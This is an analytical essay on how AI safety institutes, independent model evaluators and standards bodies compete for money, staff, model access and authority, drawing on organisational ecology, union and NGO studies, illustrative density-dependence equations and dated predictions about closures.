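# Competition and survival among AI safety institutes, evaluators and standards bodies

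## Who the organisations are and what they need to survive

AI safety institutes, evaluators and standards bodies test advanced AI models, examine the companies that develop them, or write the standards for doing either. Most of the institutes and specialised evaluators were founded in 2023 or later. Governments set up some of them, donors and investors paid for others, and AI companies supply the models and part of the money. Many do similar work, which raises the question of how their growing number affects each one's money, staff and influence, and which of them are likely to close, merge or last.

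A *state institute* is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In May 2026 the American one, CAISI (then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers take part voluntarily and often provide versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do without them.

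An *evaluator* is a non-governmental organisation, non-profit or commercial, that tests AI models or examines their developers' safety practices. One example is METR, an American non-profit whose staff reviewed the method and evidence behind Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count this review among the first real audits of a leading developer, but at the lowest of the four levels of assurance they define.

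A *standards body* writes technical standards by an agreed procedure. Two of the best known, ISO and IEC, jointly publish ISO/IEC 27001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its information security. Outside auditors certify companies against it. Brundage and colleagues describe this sort of certification as mature and widespread, whereas checks on risks specific to AI, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), are much less developed.

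### The founding wave

The first evaluators came slightly before the institutes. METR began in 2022 as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, and split off the following year. Apollo Research, a London group that mostly tests models for deception, opened in 2023. The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. The taskforce changed its name in September and became the AI Safety Institute in November, the month Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park (Araujo, Fort and Guest, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024.

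Other governments gave the job to existing bodies. Singapore designated its Digital Trust Centre, which had been running since 2022. The European Union chose its AI Office, whose main job is enforcing the EU's AI Act. By October 2024, seven jurisdictions had an institute or something similar, according to Araujo and colleagues. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a September 2024 brief from the think tank CFG, says countries rushed partly because each wanted to shape international rules according to its own vision.

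In 2024 the institutes formed an international network. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its title and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

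Governments have continued to found institutes. Germany joined the agreement behind the network in 2024, but its National Security Council did not decide to set up an institute until 2026 (The Decoder, *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*). Malaysia announced one the same year, and may have announced two. *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*, from the technology site Lowyat.NET, describes a new Malaysian AI Safety Institute and a national AI company, launched on the same day, that is to act as the country's "AI Security Institute". Britain, which already has the largest institute, added plans in October 2026 for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million in funding, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

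New evaluators appeared too. Transluce, which specialises in the inner workings of models, started in 2024. AVERI, where Brundage works, is newer still. In December 2025 both helped found the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards. The other six founders were METR, RAND, SecureBio, Meridian Labs, the Collective Intelligence Project and HAL, a Princeton University group. All eight are in the United States or Britain.

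### How many there are

The best count of state institutes is ten, the membership of the network at its 2026 meeting in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The total would rise to twelve if institutes in Germany and Malaysia both open. The ten do not include a Chinese AI Safety Network, in which Araujo and colleagues saw little government involvement in 2024.

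Membership of the network is only a loose guide to which countries have an institute or test models. Australia ran its own tests in two of the network's joint exercises in 2025 (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). Yet its government announced an institute only at the end of that year, with an opening planned for early 2026 (Lundie, *Australia To Establish AI Safety Institute*, 2025). Adan and colleagues coded what every member did in the three published joint exercises and found no record of anyone from Kenya or Canada running a model. Staff from both countries translated and annotated. The Kenyans also devised new test tasks on fraud and phishing, which the lead institute then ran and scored. The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose that role or had no alternative. Eight of the ten members have therefore demonstrably tested a model in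 a joint exercise.

There were at least thirteen evaluators as of January 2026. This count includes the Forum's eight founders and five more that Brundage and colleagues give as examples of testers (Apollo Research, Irregular, FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs). Some developers, including Google DeepMind, typically do not disclose which outside evaluators they work with, so there may well be others that are not publicly known. Adding the three projects that grade companies' published safety frameworks (AI Lab Watch, SaferAI's ratings and the AI Safety Index) would raise the minimum to sixteen.

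The thirteen also differ in how much they depend on testing AI models. RAND, a research institute that has existed since the 1940s, could stop testing them without closing, but Apollo Research probably could not.

Standards bodies are even harder to count, because AI is a small part of what they do. Counting only the familiar names, at least three were writing AI standards in 2026: the joint committee of ISO and IEC, its European counterpart at CEN-CENELEC, and the engineers' association IEEE.

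Brundage and colleagues estimate that non-profits and state institutes together have only a few hundred full-time employees dedicated to safety evaluation. They give METR roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute (so named since 2025) had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and CAISI had far less. Without CAISI, these add up to somewhere between 140 and 170 people, so a good part of the estimated few hundred must work at organisations the estimate doesn't list. The staff ranges are also wide enough that METR could double in size and stay within its own.

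The estimate dates from January 2026. In October the British government promised its institute another £120 million, as Eastern Eye reported, which ought to pay for more staff. By contrast, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report of 8 November, describes departures and the lack of a permanent leader at the American centre, which had by then become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Neither report contains a new headcount.

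### Where their work overlaps

In 2024 Araujo and colleagues identified three core functions of the first institutes: research, standards and cooperation, with model testing central to all three. Critics were already complaining that the institutes duplicated the work of standards bodies. By 2026 the functions were spread across the three kinds of organisation roughly as follows.

| Function | State institutes | Evaluators | Standards bodies |
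|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Core work | Core work, often in one area of risk | None; auditors certify against their standards |
| Research | Own research, and grants to outsiders | Own research, largely on test methods | Little |
| Standards | Guidance, and drafts for standards bodies | A shared minimum standard, AEF-1 | Core work |
| Coordination | A ten-member network; a US consortium | The AI Evaluator Forum | Committees of national delegates or engineers |

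The standards row is the most crowded. In 2026, an evaluator who wanted instructions on how to run a test could choose from at least four sets, none of which came from a standards body. The American centre, which is housed in NIST, had draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations (NIST, 2026). The international network completed its own guidance for third-party evaluators, which UK AISI presents as a complement to NIST's. The AI Evaluator Forum wrote AEF-1, a list of minimum conditions for a credible evaluation, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, had published a statement of best practices.

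Organisations whose work overlaps can also cooperate. NIST runs a consortium of companies, universities and other groups, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* explains that one of its task groups will write "zero drafts", early texts of standards for private standards bodies to take up and finish. NIST, a government body, would then be supplying the standards bodies. It is unclear how much it has supplied so far. The consortium grew from about 200 members to about 280, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* points out that NIST has not made public any record of its meetings or accomplishments.

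OpenAI, whose models the British institute tests, helps fund the institute's research grants. The grants come from the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on making AI systems act as their makers intend. By February 2026 the project had over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a notice from DSIT, the institute's parent department.

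### What they need

The most obvious need is money. Taxpayers fund the state institutes, in very unequal amounts. According to figures CFG collected in 2024, Britain initially put in over £100 million, Canada set aside 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, and the United States provided $10 million for one year. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators generally rely on both philanthropy and payments from AI companies.

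Some of the support comes in kind. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the British biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Adan and colleagues, who studied twelve African evaluation projects alongside the joint exercises, consider a philanthropic grant to be under the evaluator's control for as long as it runs, but a provider's credits to be only partly so, because the provider can take them back.

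**Skilled staff** are scarce because the same people can work for AI companies, which pay more than governments. Bitkom, the German IT industry association, has asked for salaries outside the normal public pay scales at the planned German institute. CFG observed that the EU's AI Office still had no head for its AI safety unit more than 104 days after the Office's launch. By contrast, within its first 81 days the British taskforce had recruited people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies.

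**Access to models** varies in depth. With "black-box" access, a tester can send a model questions and read its answers. "Gray-box" access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the reasoning it writes out before answering, and "white-box" access includes the model's weights. A tester may also need documents, training data or interviews with staff. The developer nearly always decides how much access to give. Brundage and colleagues report that most evaluators get black-box access, and that those who see a model before its release rarely get it more than a few weeks ahead.

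A large budget does not guarantee access to new models. In October 2026 a British minister confirmed that the country's institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model. But a month earlier the institute had disclosed that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports.

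**Authority** means that someone has to listen to the organisation, or does so voluntarily. The first institutes had no regulatory powers and relied on developers choosing to fix the problems that testers found. The British and American institutes can both point to cases where developers did so before a release. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can enforce a law. Evaluators sometimes gain authority from legislation too. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to undergo independent external evaluation, at least if they can find a qualified evaluator. An organisation can also lose authority without any change in the law if it stops publishing, because unpublished findings reach few people. By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the American centre had stopped publishing its reports.

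These needs affect one another. A tester that gets early access finds things worth reporting, which brings attention and makes it easier to raise money and hire. This presumably works in reverse too.

### The terms, and four views of what comes next

*Organisational ecology* is the study of how groups of similar organisations grow and shrink as new ones open and old ones disappear. Sociologists borrowed much of its vocabulary from biology. A *population* is a set of organisations of one kind that depend on the same resources, and its *density* is the number of them at a given time. By the count above, the density of state institutes in 2026 was ten. A *niche* is the combination of tasks, funders and clients that can support an organisation. SecureBio's niche is testing biological risks. *Carrying capacity* is the number of organisations that the available resources can sustain. Nobody can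 observe it directly, and it changes whenever a government or donor decides to give more or less.

An *exit* is the end of an organisation, either because it closes or because another absorbs it. A change of name or mandate is a separate event, so the American institute, which has had three names in three years, has not exited. Likewise, Singapore's centre joined the population without being newly founded. *Consolidation* is a shift of resources towards fewer organisations. It can result from mergers and acquisitions or from unequal growth, so a field can consolidate while every organisation in it survives.

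No one appears to have fitted an ecological model to AI institutes, evaluators or standards bodies, so the four main predictions to test are inferences from other fields. Organisational ecologists would expect growth in the number of these organisations to help them at first, by making them familiar and accepted, and later to harm them, as competition forces some to close. Scholars of global institutions have reason to expect the overlap between them to last, because organisations settle into different niches and often help one another. Resource dependence theory implies that an organisation's survival depends on whoever controls a resource it cannot replace, usually a government or an AI company. The economics of auditing suggests that where companies choose and pay their own evaluators, lenient evaluators will win the clients.

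## The view that a crowded field leads to closures

Organisational ecology began as a dispute about how organisations change. Hannan and Freeman (1977) argued in *The Population Ecology of Organizations* that organisations rarely manage to change much, so a population changes mainly through competition and selection, as some organisations disappear and different ones open. Most scholars in the 1970s thought instead that organisations adapt, with managers noticing that conditions have shifted and altering what the organisation does. If Hannan and Freeman are right, crowding is dangerous, because an organisation that loses its funders to a rival cannot easily turn into something else.

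### Why organisations close instead of changing

Ecologists call this difficulty *structural inertia*. Some of it comes from inside the organisation, which has already paid for equipment and training that suit its present work. Its managers know only part of what is going on, and departments that would shrink in a reorganisation fight it. Outside the organisation, the law may make it hard to enter a new line of work, and people who support the organisation for one purpose may not support it for another.

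Selection also favours organisations that are slow to change. Funders and clients prefer those that do reliable work and can account for how they did it. This takes settled routines, which are hard to alter. A big reorganisation is risky because the old routines stop before the new ones work. Organisational ecologists therefore expect attempts at radical change to raise the risk of closure.

This could happen to an AI evaluator. If developers began doing all their biological testing themselves, SecureBio would struggle to switch to testing for deception, because its biologists' expertise would be of little use there. RAND would cope better because it does other work. Inertia has limits. The British institute has survived its changes of name, but this counts against the theory only if its core work also changed.

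In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that young organisations are especially fragile, which he called the *liability of newness*. The staff of a new organisation have to learn their jobs while working with strangers, and outsiders have no record by which to judge it. These problems fade with age, so the risk of closing falls. In a variant, the *liability of adolescence*, a new organisation is protected at first by its initial money and goodwill, and the risk jumps when they run out. An evaluator that opens with a three-year grant would fit the variant better, and its risk would be highest in the fourth year. Many of the AI institutes and evaluators from the founding wave could be reaching that point about now.

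### How numbers help and then harm

Organisational ecologists think that having more organisations of the same kind can help each one when there are few of them. When only one or two exist, anyone who wants to start another has to explain what it is for and why it should take that form, which is no longer necessary once there are enough of them. Hannan and Freeman (1987) add in *The Ecology of Organizational Founding* that numbers also help because existing organisations are often the only places where future founders can learn the work. METR, for example, started as a team inside another non-profit.

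Competition works against these benefits. As the number of organisations grows, fewer funders, recruits and clients remain for a newcomer, investors become reluctant, and the existing organisations may try to keep others out. Each additional organisation also adds less to the group's acceptance than the one before it, but more to the competition. A rising number should therefore increase foundings and lower the risk of closing at first, then do the reverse. This theory is called density dependence. Hannan and Freeman set it out at length in *Organizational Ecology* (1989), as did Hannan and Glenn Carroll in *Dynamics of Organizational Populations* (1992).

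A simple version needs two equations, in which N is the density:

founding rate = a · exp(0.08N − 0.001N²)

death rate per organisation = b · exp(−0.06N + 0.00075N²)

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The constant a is the number of organisations that would open each year in an empty field, and b is the yearly risk of closing in that same field. In the founding equation, 0.08N represents legitimation and 0.001N² represents competition. With 10 organisations, these terms are 0.8 and 0.1, so legitimation has a much larger effect. With 80, both are 6.4 and they cancel out. The death equation has the opposite signs because whatever encourages foundings should also protect existing organisations.

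**All these numbers are invented** to show how the model behaves. The results below use a = 2 and b = 0.1.

| Organisations (N) | Foundings per year | Yearly risk for each | Exits per year | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 5.9% | 0.6 | +3.4 |
| 20 | 6.6 | 4.1% | 0.8 | +5.8 |
| 40 | 9.9 | 3.0% | 1.2 | +8.7 |
| 60 | 6.6 | 4.1% | 2.4 | +4.2 |
| 70 | 4.0 | 5.9% | 4.1 | −0.1 |
| 80 | 2.0 | 10.0% | 8.0 | −6.0 |

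Foundings peak at N = 40 (0.08 / (2 × 0.001)). The risk of closing is also lowest at 40 (0.06 / (2 × 0.00075)), although the two turning points need not coincide in a real population. The population keeps growing after 40 because foundings still outnumber exits, and it settles just under 70, the carrying capacity in this example. A field that began with 10 organisations would pass 60 in its eighth year.

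At 70 organisations the total is steady, but about four close each year and four new ones replace them, which a count of the total would not show. Growth is fastest at 40, where additional organisations start to do harm, so rapid growth is not evidence that there is plenty of room.

Suppose funding falls, so that at any given density half as many organisations open and each is twice as likely to close (a = 1, b = 0.2). Foundings still peak when the field has 40 organisations, but the balance point drops from about 70 to about 55. If the field had 70 organisations when funding was cut, the first year would bring two foundings and about eight exits. After five years the field would have about 57 organisations, a net loss of 13 resulting from around 28 exits and 15 foundings.

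*The End of the Age of NGOs*, a 2025 article on the decline of international charities, describes how their funding began to dry up as the American government closed USAID, its foreign aid agency. Such a cut would cause closures even in an uncrowded field, so anyone who blames crowding for a wave of closures has to rule out a loss of funding.

### Room at the edges, and bad years to start

Small organisations do not always suffer when a few large ones dominate a market. Carroll explained why in 1985 with a theory now known as *resource partitioning*. Generalists compete for the centre of the market, where demand is greatest and size is an advantage. The winners offer much the same thing to the same customers, which leaves unusual needs unmet. Specialists can survive by meeting those needs. After a few national brewers came to dominate the American beer market, for example, small breweries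 multiplied by making beers that the big ones didn't.

In AI testing, the British institute and two or three large evaluators might take most of the general work, while smaller groups survived by specialising in one type of risk or one region's languages. The field would then consolidate with few organisations leaving it. This is an inference from other markets, and it depends on someone being willing to pay for the specialised work.

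How fast conditions change may matter too. Hannan and Freeman suggested in 1977 that specialists do better in stable environments and generalists in unstable ones, according to AcaWiki's summary of their later work, *Niche width and the dynamics of organizational populations*. But ecologists make an exception for environments that swing widely and quickly, where specialists do better because generalists are always maintaining abilities they aren't using. AI is not a stable environment, but it is hard to say whether the exception applies to AI evaluation.

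Organisations that open in crowded years may also stay weaker, even if the crowd later thins out. Carroll and Hannan proposed this effect in 1989 and called it *density delay*. In their account, founders in crowded years raise less money and hire from the recruits who are left. Older organisations already occupy the best niches, so the newcomers settle in worse ones, and inertia keeps them there.

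Suppose (again with an invented number) that each competitor present when an organisation opens raises its later risk of closing by 1 per cent. An evaluator that opened among 60 others would then have a risk about 64 per cent higher, in every later year, than one that opened among 10. Density delay could also make a population overshoot, because the weak organisations founded in the peak years fail later and the total then falls.

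### Evidence from unions and charities

Hannan and Freeman chose labour unions for their 1987 test partly because some unions are large and powerful, and critics claimed that ecology applied only to small, weak organisations. They collected the histories of American national unions from 1836 to 1985, including 479 foundings. Their founding equation has a power of N in place of the first term in the one above, but it produces the same sort of hump. The founding rate peaked when there were about 100 unions, at roughly twice its level with 10. In 1954, when the number of unions reached its maximum of 211, the rate was about the same as it had been with 20.

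The pattern held when Hannan and Freeman allowed for immigration, economic depressions and several other conditions. In separate work, they found that the rate at which unions disbanded first fell and then rose with increasing density, as the theory predicts. This is the most direct evidence here that crowding causes organisations other than businesses to close.

The union figures also show that the number of organizations is a poor measure of their resources. The number of unions levelled off about 40 years before their total membership began to grow rapidly, so the new members mostly joined existing unions. More money for AI testing could likewise enlarge existing evaluators without supporting new ones. Among the unions that ended, 270 merged or were absorbed and 203 disbanded.

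One kind of organisation can also crowd out another without being crowded out in return. Fewer craft unions opened as industrial unions, which recruit everyone in a workplace, became more numerous, but the number of craft unions had no such effect on industrial ones. State institutes might discourage new evaluators while being unaffected by them, or the reverse. Researchers would not see this if they counted each population separately.

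Charities are a closer comparison. In *Density and Decline in the Founding of International NGOs*, Bush and Hadden (2019) analysed more than four thousand American organisations working abroad in conservation, democracy assistance, health and relief between 1992 and 2012. In all four sectors, annual foundings rose and then fell. Democracy assistance had 64 foundings in 2002 but only eight in 2005, while funding was still growing. Conservation peaked at 16 foundings in 2003 and had fewer than five a year after 2005. Each sector peaked in a different year, so a single outside shock is unlikely to explain the declines.

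Bush and Hadden then used regressions to test whether something other than density could explain the pattern. They controlled for American aid spending, attention from newspapers and Congress, the activity of intergovernmental organisations, and the age of each sector. Foundings still rose and then fell as density increased. After controlling for density, higher aid spending was associated with slightly fewer foundings, if anything.

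Their interviews give a better idea of how people in the field experienced the change. In 1980 the American branch of the World Wildlife Fund gave another charity, the Nature Conservancy, $500,000 to help it start working abroad. Twenty years later, the founder of Pandas International asked an existing panda organisation for advice and was told not to bother. The founders of a wildlife charity in 2009 looked for and found a group of donors whom nobody else was approaching, but other organisations soon noticed and approached them too, so a gap at the edge of the field may not stay open for long.

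However, the main regression model does not explain the decline in conservation. It pools all four sectors, and its published coefficients put the turning point at roughly 1,150 organisations, though because of rounding the true figure could be anywhere between about 750 and 2,350. Relief, with 2,366 organisations in 2012, was large enough to pass it. Conservation had only about 60 at its largest, so the pooled curve would put it on the rising side throughout, even though its foundings plainly fell. That fall fits the general theory, but conservation must have a different turning point, or its foundings must have fallen for another reason.

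The study also offers little support for resource partitioning. Bush and Hadden found that fewer organisations were founded where the top 1 per cent held a larger share of the revenue, whereas Carroll's theory would imply more specialists there. They did not separate specialists from generalists, so this is weak evidence against the theory. In democracy assistance, competition spread the money more widely, and the top 1 per cent's share fell from 54 per cent in 1992 to 12 per cent in 2010.

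More importantly, Bush and Hadden studied only foundings, and a crowded field could discourage new charities without closing existing ones. Mayer (2025), in *Connecting founding and dissolution*, used data on non-profits in American counties from 2010 to 2016 and concluded that competition, the concentration of resources and the size of government all matter for both foundings and closures. This makes it more plausible that a crowded field leads to more closures as well as fewer foundings, at least among non-profits that share a county.

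### Evidence from intergovernmental organisations

State institutes resemble intergovernmental organisations in that governments create and pay for both. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, found that 218 of the 561 intergovernmental organisations created between 1815 and 2005, or 39 per cent, no longer existed by 2015. Of those 218, 22 per cent ceased to exist within ten years of founding and 51 per cent within twenty. Scholars had previously assumed that such organisations hardly ever die.

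That looks like a liability of newness, though the shares exaggerate it, because an organisation founded in 1990 could only have died young. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's survival estimates, which are better evidence, drop fairly quickly during an organisation's first three decades, then level off at around 50 years. She warns that age may stand in for other things, such as the circumstances of an organisation's founding. Among the organisations that faced the First World War, the survivors were no older on average than those that died.

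Successors replaced 61 of the organisations that died, and member states dissolved 58. Only 40 merged with or joined another organisation, so absorption was less common than among unions. Another 48 faded away, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted these as dead only after ten years of inactivity. Official lists may therefore include organisations that are no longer active.

Organisations with many members had a lower risk of ending, as did those open to the whole world. Technical and scientific organisations had a risk about 40 per cent lower than economic ones, and when they did end, they were more likely than other kinds to merge or have a successor. *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that governments dissolve the largest organisations much less often than minor ones, with only 21 cases since 1815.

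Several of the oldest survivors set technical standards, including the International Telecommunication Union, founded in 1865, and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, founded in 1875. ISO and IEC are not intergovernmental, but they share the technical purpose and wide membership that seem to help organizations survive. On this evidence, standards bodies should be the least likely of the three populations in AI to close. The state institutes are also technical, but each belongs to one government and none is old.

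None of this shows that crowding caused the closures. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suspects that growing competition explains those after the Cold War, when 18 per cent of existing organisations ended within a decade, compared with 5 per cent in the 1980s. But her statistical model does not include density, and the collapse of the Soviet bloc is an obvious rival explanation. *What Kills International Organizations?*, which covers 1815 to 2016, gives outside shocks a leading role.

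The rates are a useful benchmark. Even in the 1940s, the worst decade, 29 per cent of intergovernmental organisations ended, which is only about 3 per cent a year. At that rate, one of ten state institutes would close roughly every three years. The real risk could be higher, since a government can close its own institute without other governments' agreement.

### Objections

Critics have long complained that the number of organisations is a poor measure of their legitimacy. The complaint is partly justified in AI, where the first governments to found institutes did so within months of one another, when there were still few of them. The EU's code of practice also gave evaluators some standing regardless of their number.

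Ecologists can answer that legitimation is not the only cause of the early rise in foundings, because founders also imitate one another and existing organisations train new founders. Hannan and Freeman found signs of imitation among unions, where a year with many foundings tended to bring more the next year, up to a point. This answer is consistent with the shape of the curve, but if several causes produce the same rise, we cannot infer from the rise that any one of them is at work.

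There is also good reason not to infer competition on the other side of the hump from a count of organisations. In *Identifying Competition and Mutualism Between Online Groups*, TeBlunthuis and Hill (2021) analysed large Reddit discussion groups in two ways. A conventional ecological test suggested that groups competed most when they shared many users. They then tracked clusters of related groups week by week to see whether growth in one group led to growth or decline in another. Mutualism, in which one group's growth helps another, was far more common than competition. Online groups cost almost nothing to start, so the result may not carry over to evaluators.

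Hannan and Freeman also had far more cases to study, with 479 foundings, while AI has ten state institutes and at least thirteen evaluators. If each institute had a 4 per cent risk of exit per year, the chance that all ten would survive for three years would still be about 29 per cent (0.96 to the power of 30), so three years without an exit would prove very little.

Conservation charities, of which there were only nine in 1992, show that small populations can also rise and fall. They also show the theory's greatest weakness, which Bush and Hadden acknowledge. Ecologists can predict the shape of the curve but not where it turns. Union foundings peaked when there were about 100 unions, and conservation foundings peaked when there were well under 100 charities. Thirteen evaluators could be too many, or far too few to compete seriously.

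The strongest reason to doubt this view is that **state institutes do not depend on a market for funding**. Japan's institute does not lose its budget when Germany opens one. State institutes therefore barely compete for money, though they may still compete for staff and access to models. The view fits evaluators much better, since many of them approach the same donors and the same few AI companies.

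Governments do let public bodies die, as the 218 dead intergovernmental organisations show, but crowding may protect such bodies. *Institutional overlap and the survival of intergovernmental organisations* examined 534 intergovernmental organisations and found that those whose work overlapped more with that of existing organisations were more likely to survive. This held only where the organisations had member states in common, and the link was strongest where powerful states dominated them. The proposed explanation is that states like to have several places to take a problem, so they can choose the one that suits them.

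This result is a serious problem for the view that overlap between public bodies leads to closures. It may apply better to international bodies, such as the institutes' network, than to the institutes, each of which has only one government behind it. Abbott, Green and Keohane, who brought ecology into the study of global governance, argue that stagnation in one population of organisations can open the way for another, so private organisations could also gain from trouble among public ones.

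### Three predictions

The following predictions apply the theory to evaluators, where it fits best, and assume that the field is already close to its turning point. They are inferences from unions and charities, and they include dates and thresholds so that anyone can check them.

**Fewer evaluators will open in 2028 and 2029 than in 2026 and 2027, even if total spending on outside testing grows.** An increase in openings would show that the field was not yet crowded, but it would not refute density dependence, because the theory does not set the number of organizations at which openings peak.

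**Between January 2027 and December 2029, at least three of the thirteen evaluators counted at the start of 2026 will close or join another organisation.** If each evaluator has a 10 per cent risk of exit per year, independently of the others, the chance of three or more exits is about 73 per cent. If the yearly risk is 3 per cent, the chance is about 10 per cent. Three exits would therefore be a fairly good sign that the risk is high. They would suggest that crowding is the reason only if funding had not fallen generally.

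**A larger share of the evaluators that open in 2027 will exit within five years of opening than of those that opened from 2022 to 2024.** The outcome will be known by the end of 2032. Comparing the two groups at the same age rules out the liability of newness (the tendency of young organizations to fail more often) as the reason for a difference. That leaves density delay, the lasting disadvantage of being founded in a crowded field, as one possible explanation. The earlier group is so small that a single closure could change the result.

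## The view that overlap lasts because organisations specialise and help one another

Scholars of global institutions are more hopeful about crowded fields. They argue that many organisations can work on the same subject for a long time, because each finds a task the others have left alone or because they make one another's work easier. The best-known version of this argument is *Organizational Ecology and Institutional Change in Global Governance* (2016), in which political scientists Kenneth Abbott, Jessica Green and Robert Keohane tried to explain why governments were creating fewer formal international organisations while private regulators multiplied.

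A *private transnational regulator* is an organisation that companies, charities or other private groups set up to write standards of conduct for use in many countries, and often to check that people follow them. The Forest Stewardship Council, for example, writes standards for sustainable forestry, certifies forests against them and accredits the auditors.

### Why private regulators multiplied

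The slowdown among governments shows in the number of environmental treaties. In *Organizational Ecology in World Politics*, an early draft of the argument, Abbott, Green and Keohane (2013) calculated that the number of multilateral environmental agreements in force grew by 146 per cent in the 1990s but by only 36 per cent between 2002 and 2012. These percentages exaggerate the change because the second applies to a much larger total. If there were 100 agreements in 1990, the 1990s would have added 146, and 36 per cent growth from the new total of 246 would add about 90. The number of new agreements therefore still fell substantially, by roughly 40 per cent.

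Private regulators, by contrast, barely existed before 1985. By the early 2010s, researchers counted 60 to 75 transnational bodies working on climate change, almost all founded since 2000, according to a later draft by Abbott, Green and Keohane, *Organizational Ecology and Organizational Diversity in Global Governance*.

Intergovernmental organisations are harder to start than private ones, partly because diplomats must first agree on the organisation's powers, voting rules and funding. The parties to the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, voted in 2001 to create a fund to help poor countries adapt to climate change, but the fund did not approve its first project until 2010. By contrast, a group of environmental charities and investors founded the Climate Bonds Initiative in 2010 and had a prototype standard for private "climate bonds" a year later. The comparison is a little unfair,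 because the fund had to divide money between countries, which Abbott and colleagues acknowledge may have made the negotiations unusually hard.

Private regulators are also more flexible than intergovernmental organisations, because their founders can change their task with little need for anyone else's approval. Governments supervise an intergovernmental organisation closely, and its charter limits what it can take up and usually what it can drop.

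The third reason is that private regulators look for unoccupied niches. Intergovernmental organisations tend to expand until they fill their mandates, which leaves newcomers little room. Few private regulators have the authority to keep rivals out, so they do better to go where there are none. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol published a standard in 2001 that companies could use to measure their emissions, when almost nobody else offered one. The UN's environment programme had been working on something similar, but it was never widely adopted. In 2012, 81 per cent of Global 500 companies reported emissions using standards based on the Protocol.

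The Natural Forest Standard found a gap among the many existing forestry schemes by accepting only fairly large projects that conserved or restored natural forest without commercial logging. Green-e, an American programme, checked the companies that sell carbon offsets (payments for cutting emissions elsewhere) to the public. It required other organisations to have certified the underlying projects first, so it depended on those organisations surviving.

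Abbott and colleagues call intergovernmental organisations slow but stable and private regulators rapid but fragile. AI evaluators look like the second type, since a few people with a grant can start one. State institutes are somewhere in between, since only one government has to agree to set one up. Britain went from announcing a taskforce to having an institute in about seven months.

The argument holds only if organisations can change what they do, which Hannan and Freeman doubted. Both sides could be partly right about evaluators, because a flexible mandate lets an organisation change its task but does not give its staff new skills.

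### What the climate evidence leaves open

Abbott and colleagues describe their climate study as a "plausibility probe". They chose climate policy because their explanation was especially likely to hold there, so the study shows that the explanation can work but gives little evidence of how often it does. Most of the examples are successes, and they concern how private regulators entered the field. The study does not count how many of these regulators later closed.

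Some of the cases don't fit this view. The Gold Standard, which certifies carbon offsets, acquired a smaller forestry standard called CarbonFix, which counts as an exit by the definition used here. The two main forest certifiers compete hard for members, money and the British government's approval. ISO doesn't need to look for gaps to fill, because companies around the world have adopted its voluntary standards and it faces little competition.

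Abbott and colleagues argue that where organisations do many different things, crowding depends on how much they do in total, so the number of organisations may be the wrong measure. Two or three state institutes with broad mandates could leave less room for others than a dozen evaluators that each test for one danger.

Organisations may also run out of gaps to move into. Abbott and colleagues expect competition between private regulators to intensify as their numbers grow, and the bigger ones to start defending their territory. This is close to the density dependence argument. The two views mainly disagree about how long organisations can put off competition by moving into gaps, and the climate study does not settle that question.

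### How organisations help one another

In *mutualism*, which TeBlunthuis and Hill found among Reddit groups, the presence of one organisation improves another's chances. Green and Jennifer Hadden argued in *How Did Environmental Governance Become Complex?* (2021) that environmental NGOs and international organisations have helped each other to multiply.

The Global Reporting Initiative shows how organisations working on the same problem can help one another. The UN's environment programme had tried for years to persuade businesses to report their effects on the environment. In 1997 it joined an American charity, Ceres, in founding the Initiative, a reporting scheme for companies. The UN programme then arranged the Initiative's launch at the UN General Assembly and found governments willing to host its headquarters. This gave the Initiative standing that a new private body could not have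 gained alone, and the UN programme got a reporting standard that businesses would use.

Carbon offsets are a less clear case. Abbott and colleagues cite a network analysis by Green in which about 80 per cent of private offset standards recognised the rules of the Clean Development Mechanism, the UN offset scheme under the Kyoto Protocol. Recognising those rules made private credits more likely to remain usable under future laws. The benefit to the Mechanism is less obvious. If it gained nothing, the help was one-sided, which is weaker evidence for mutualism.

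In AI, a published test method could benefit both the institute that develops it and the evaluators who use it. Suppose a state institute spends a year developing a way to measure whether a model can help someone attack a computer network, then publishes the instructions and code. An evaluator who uses them saves most of that year and gets results that readers can compare with the institute's. The institute benefits too, because outsiders find mistakes in the method and wider use of it makes the institute harder for a minister to ignore. Inspect, the British institute's free software for testing AI models, could help evaluators in this way.

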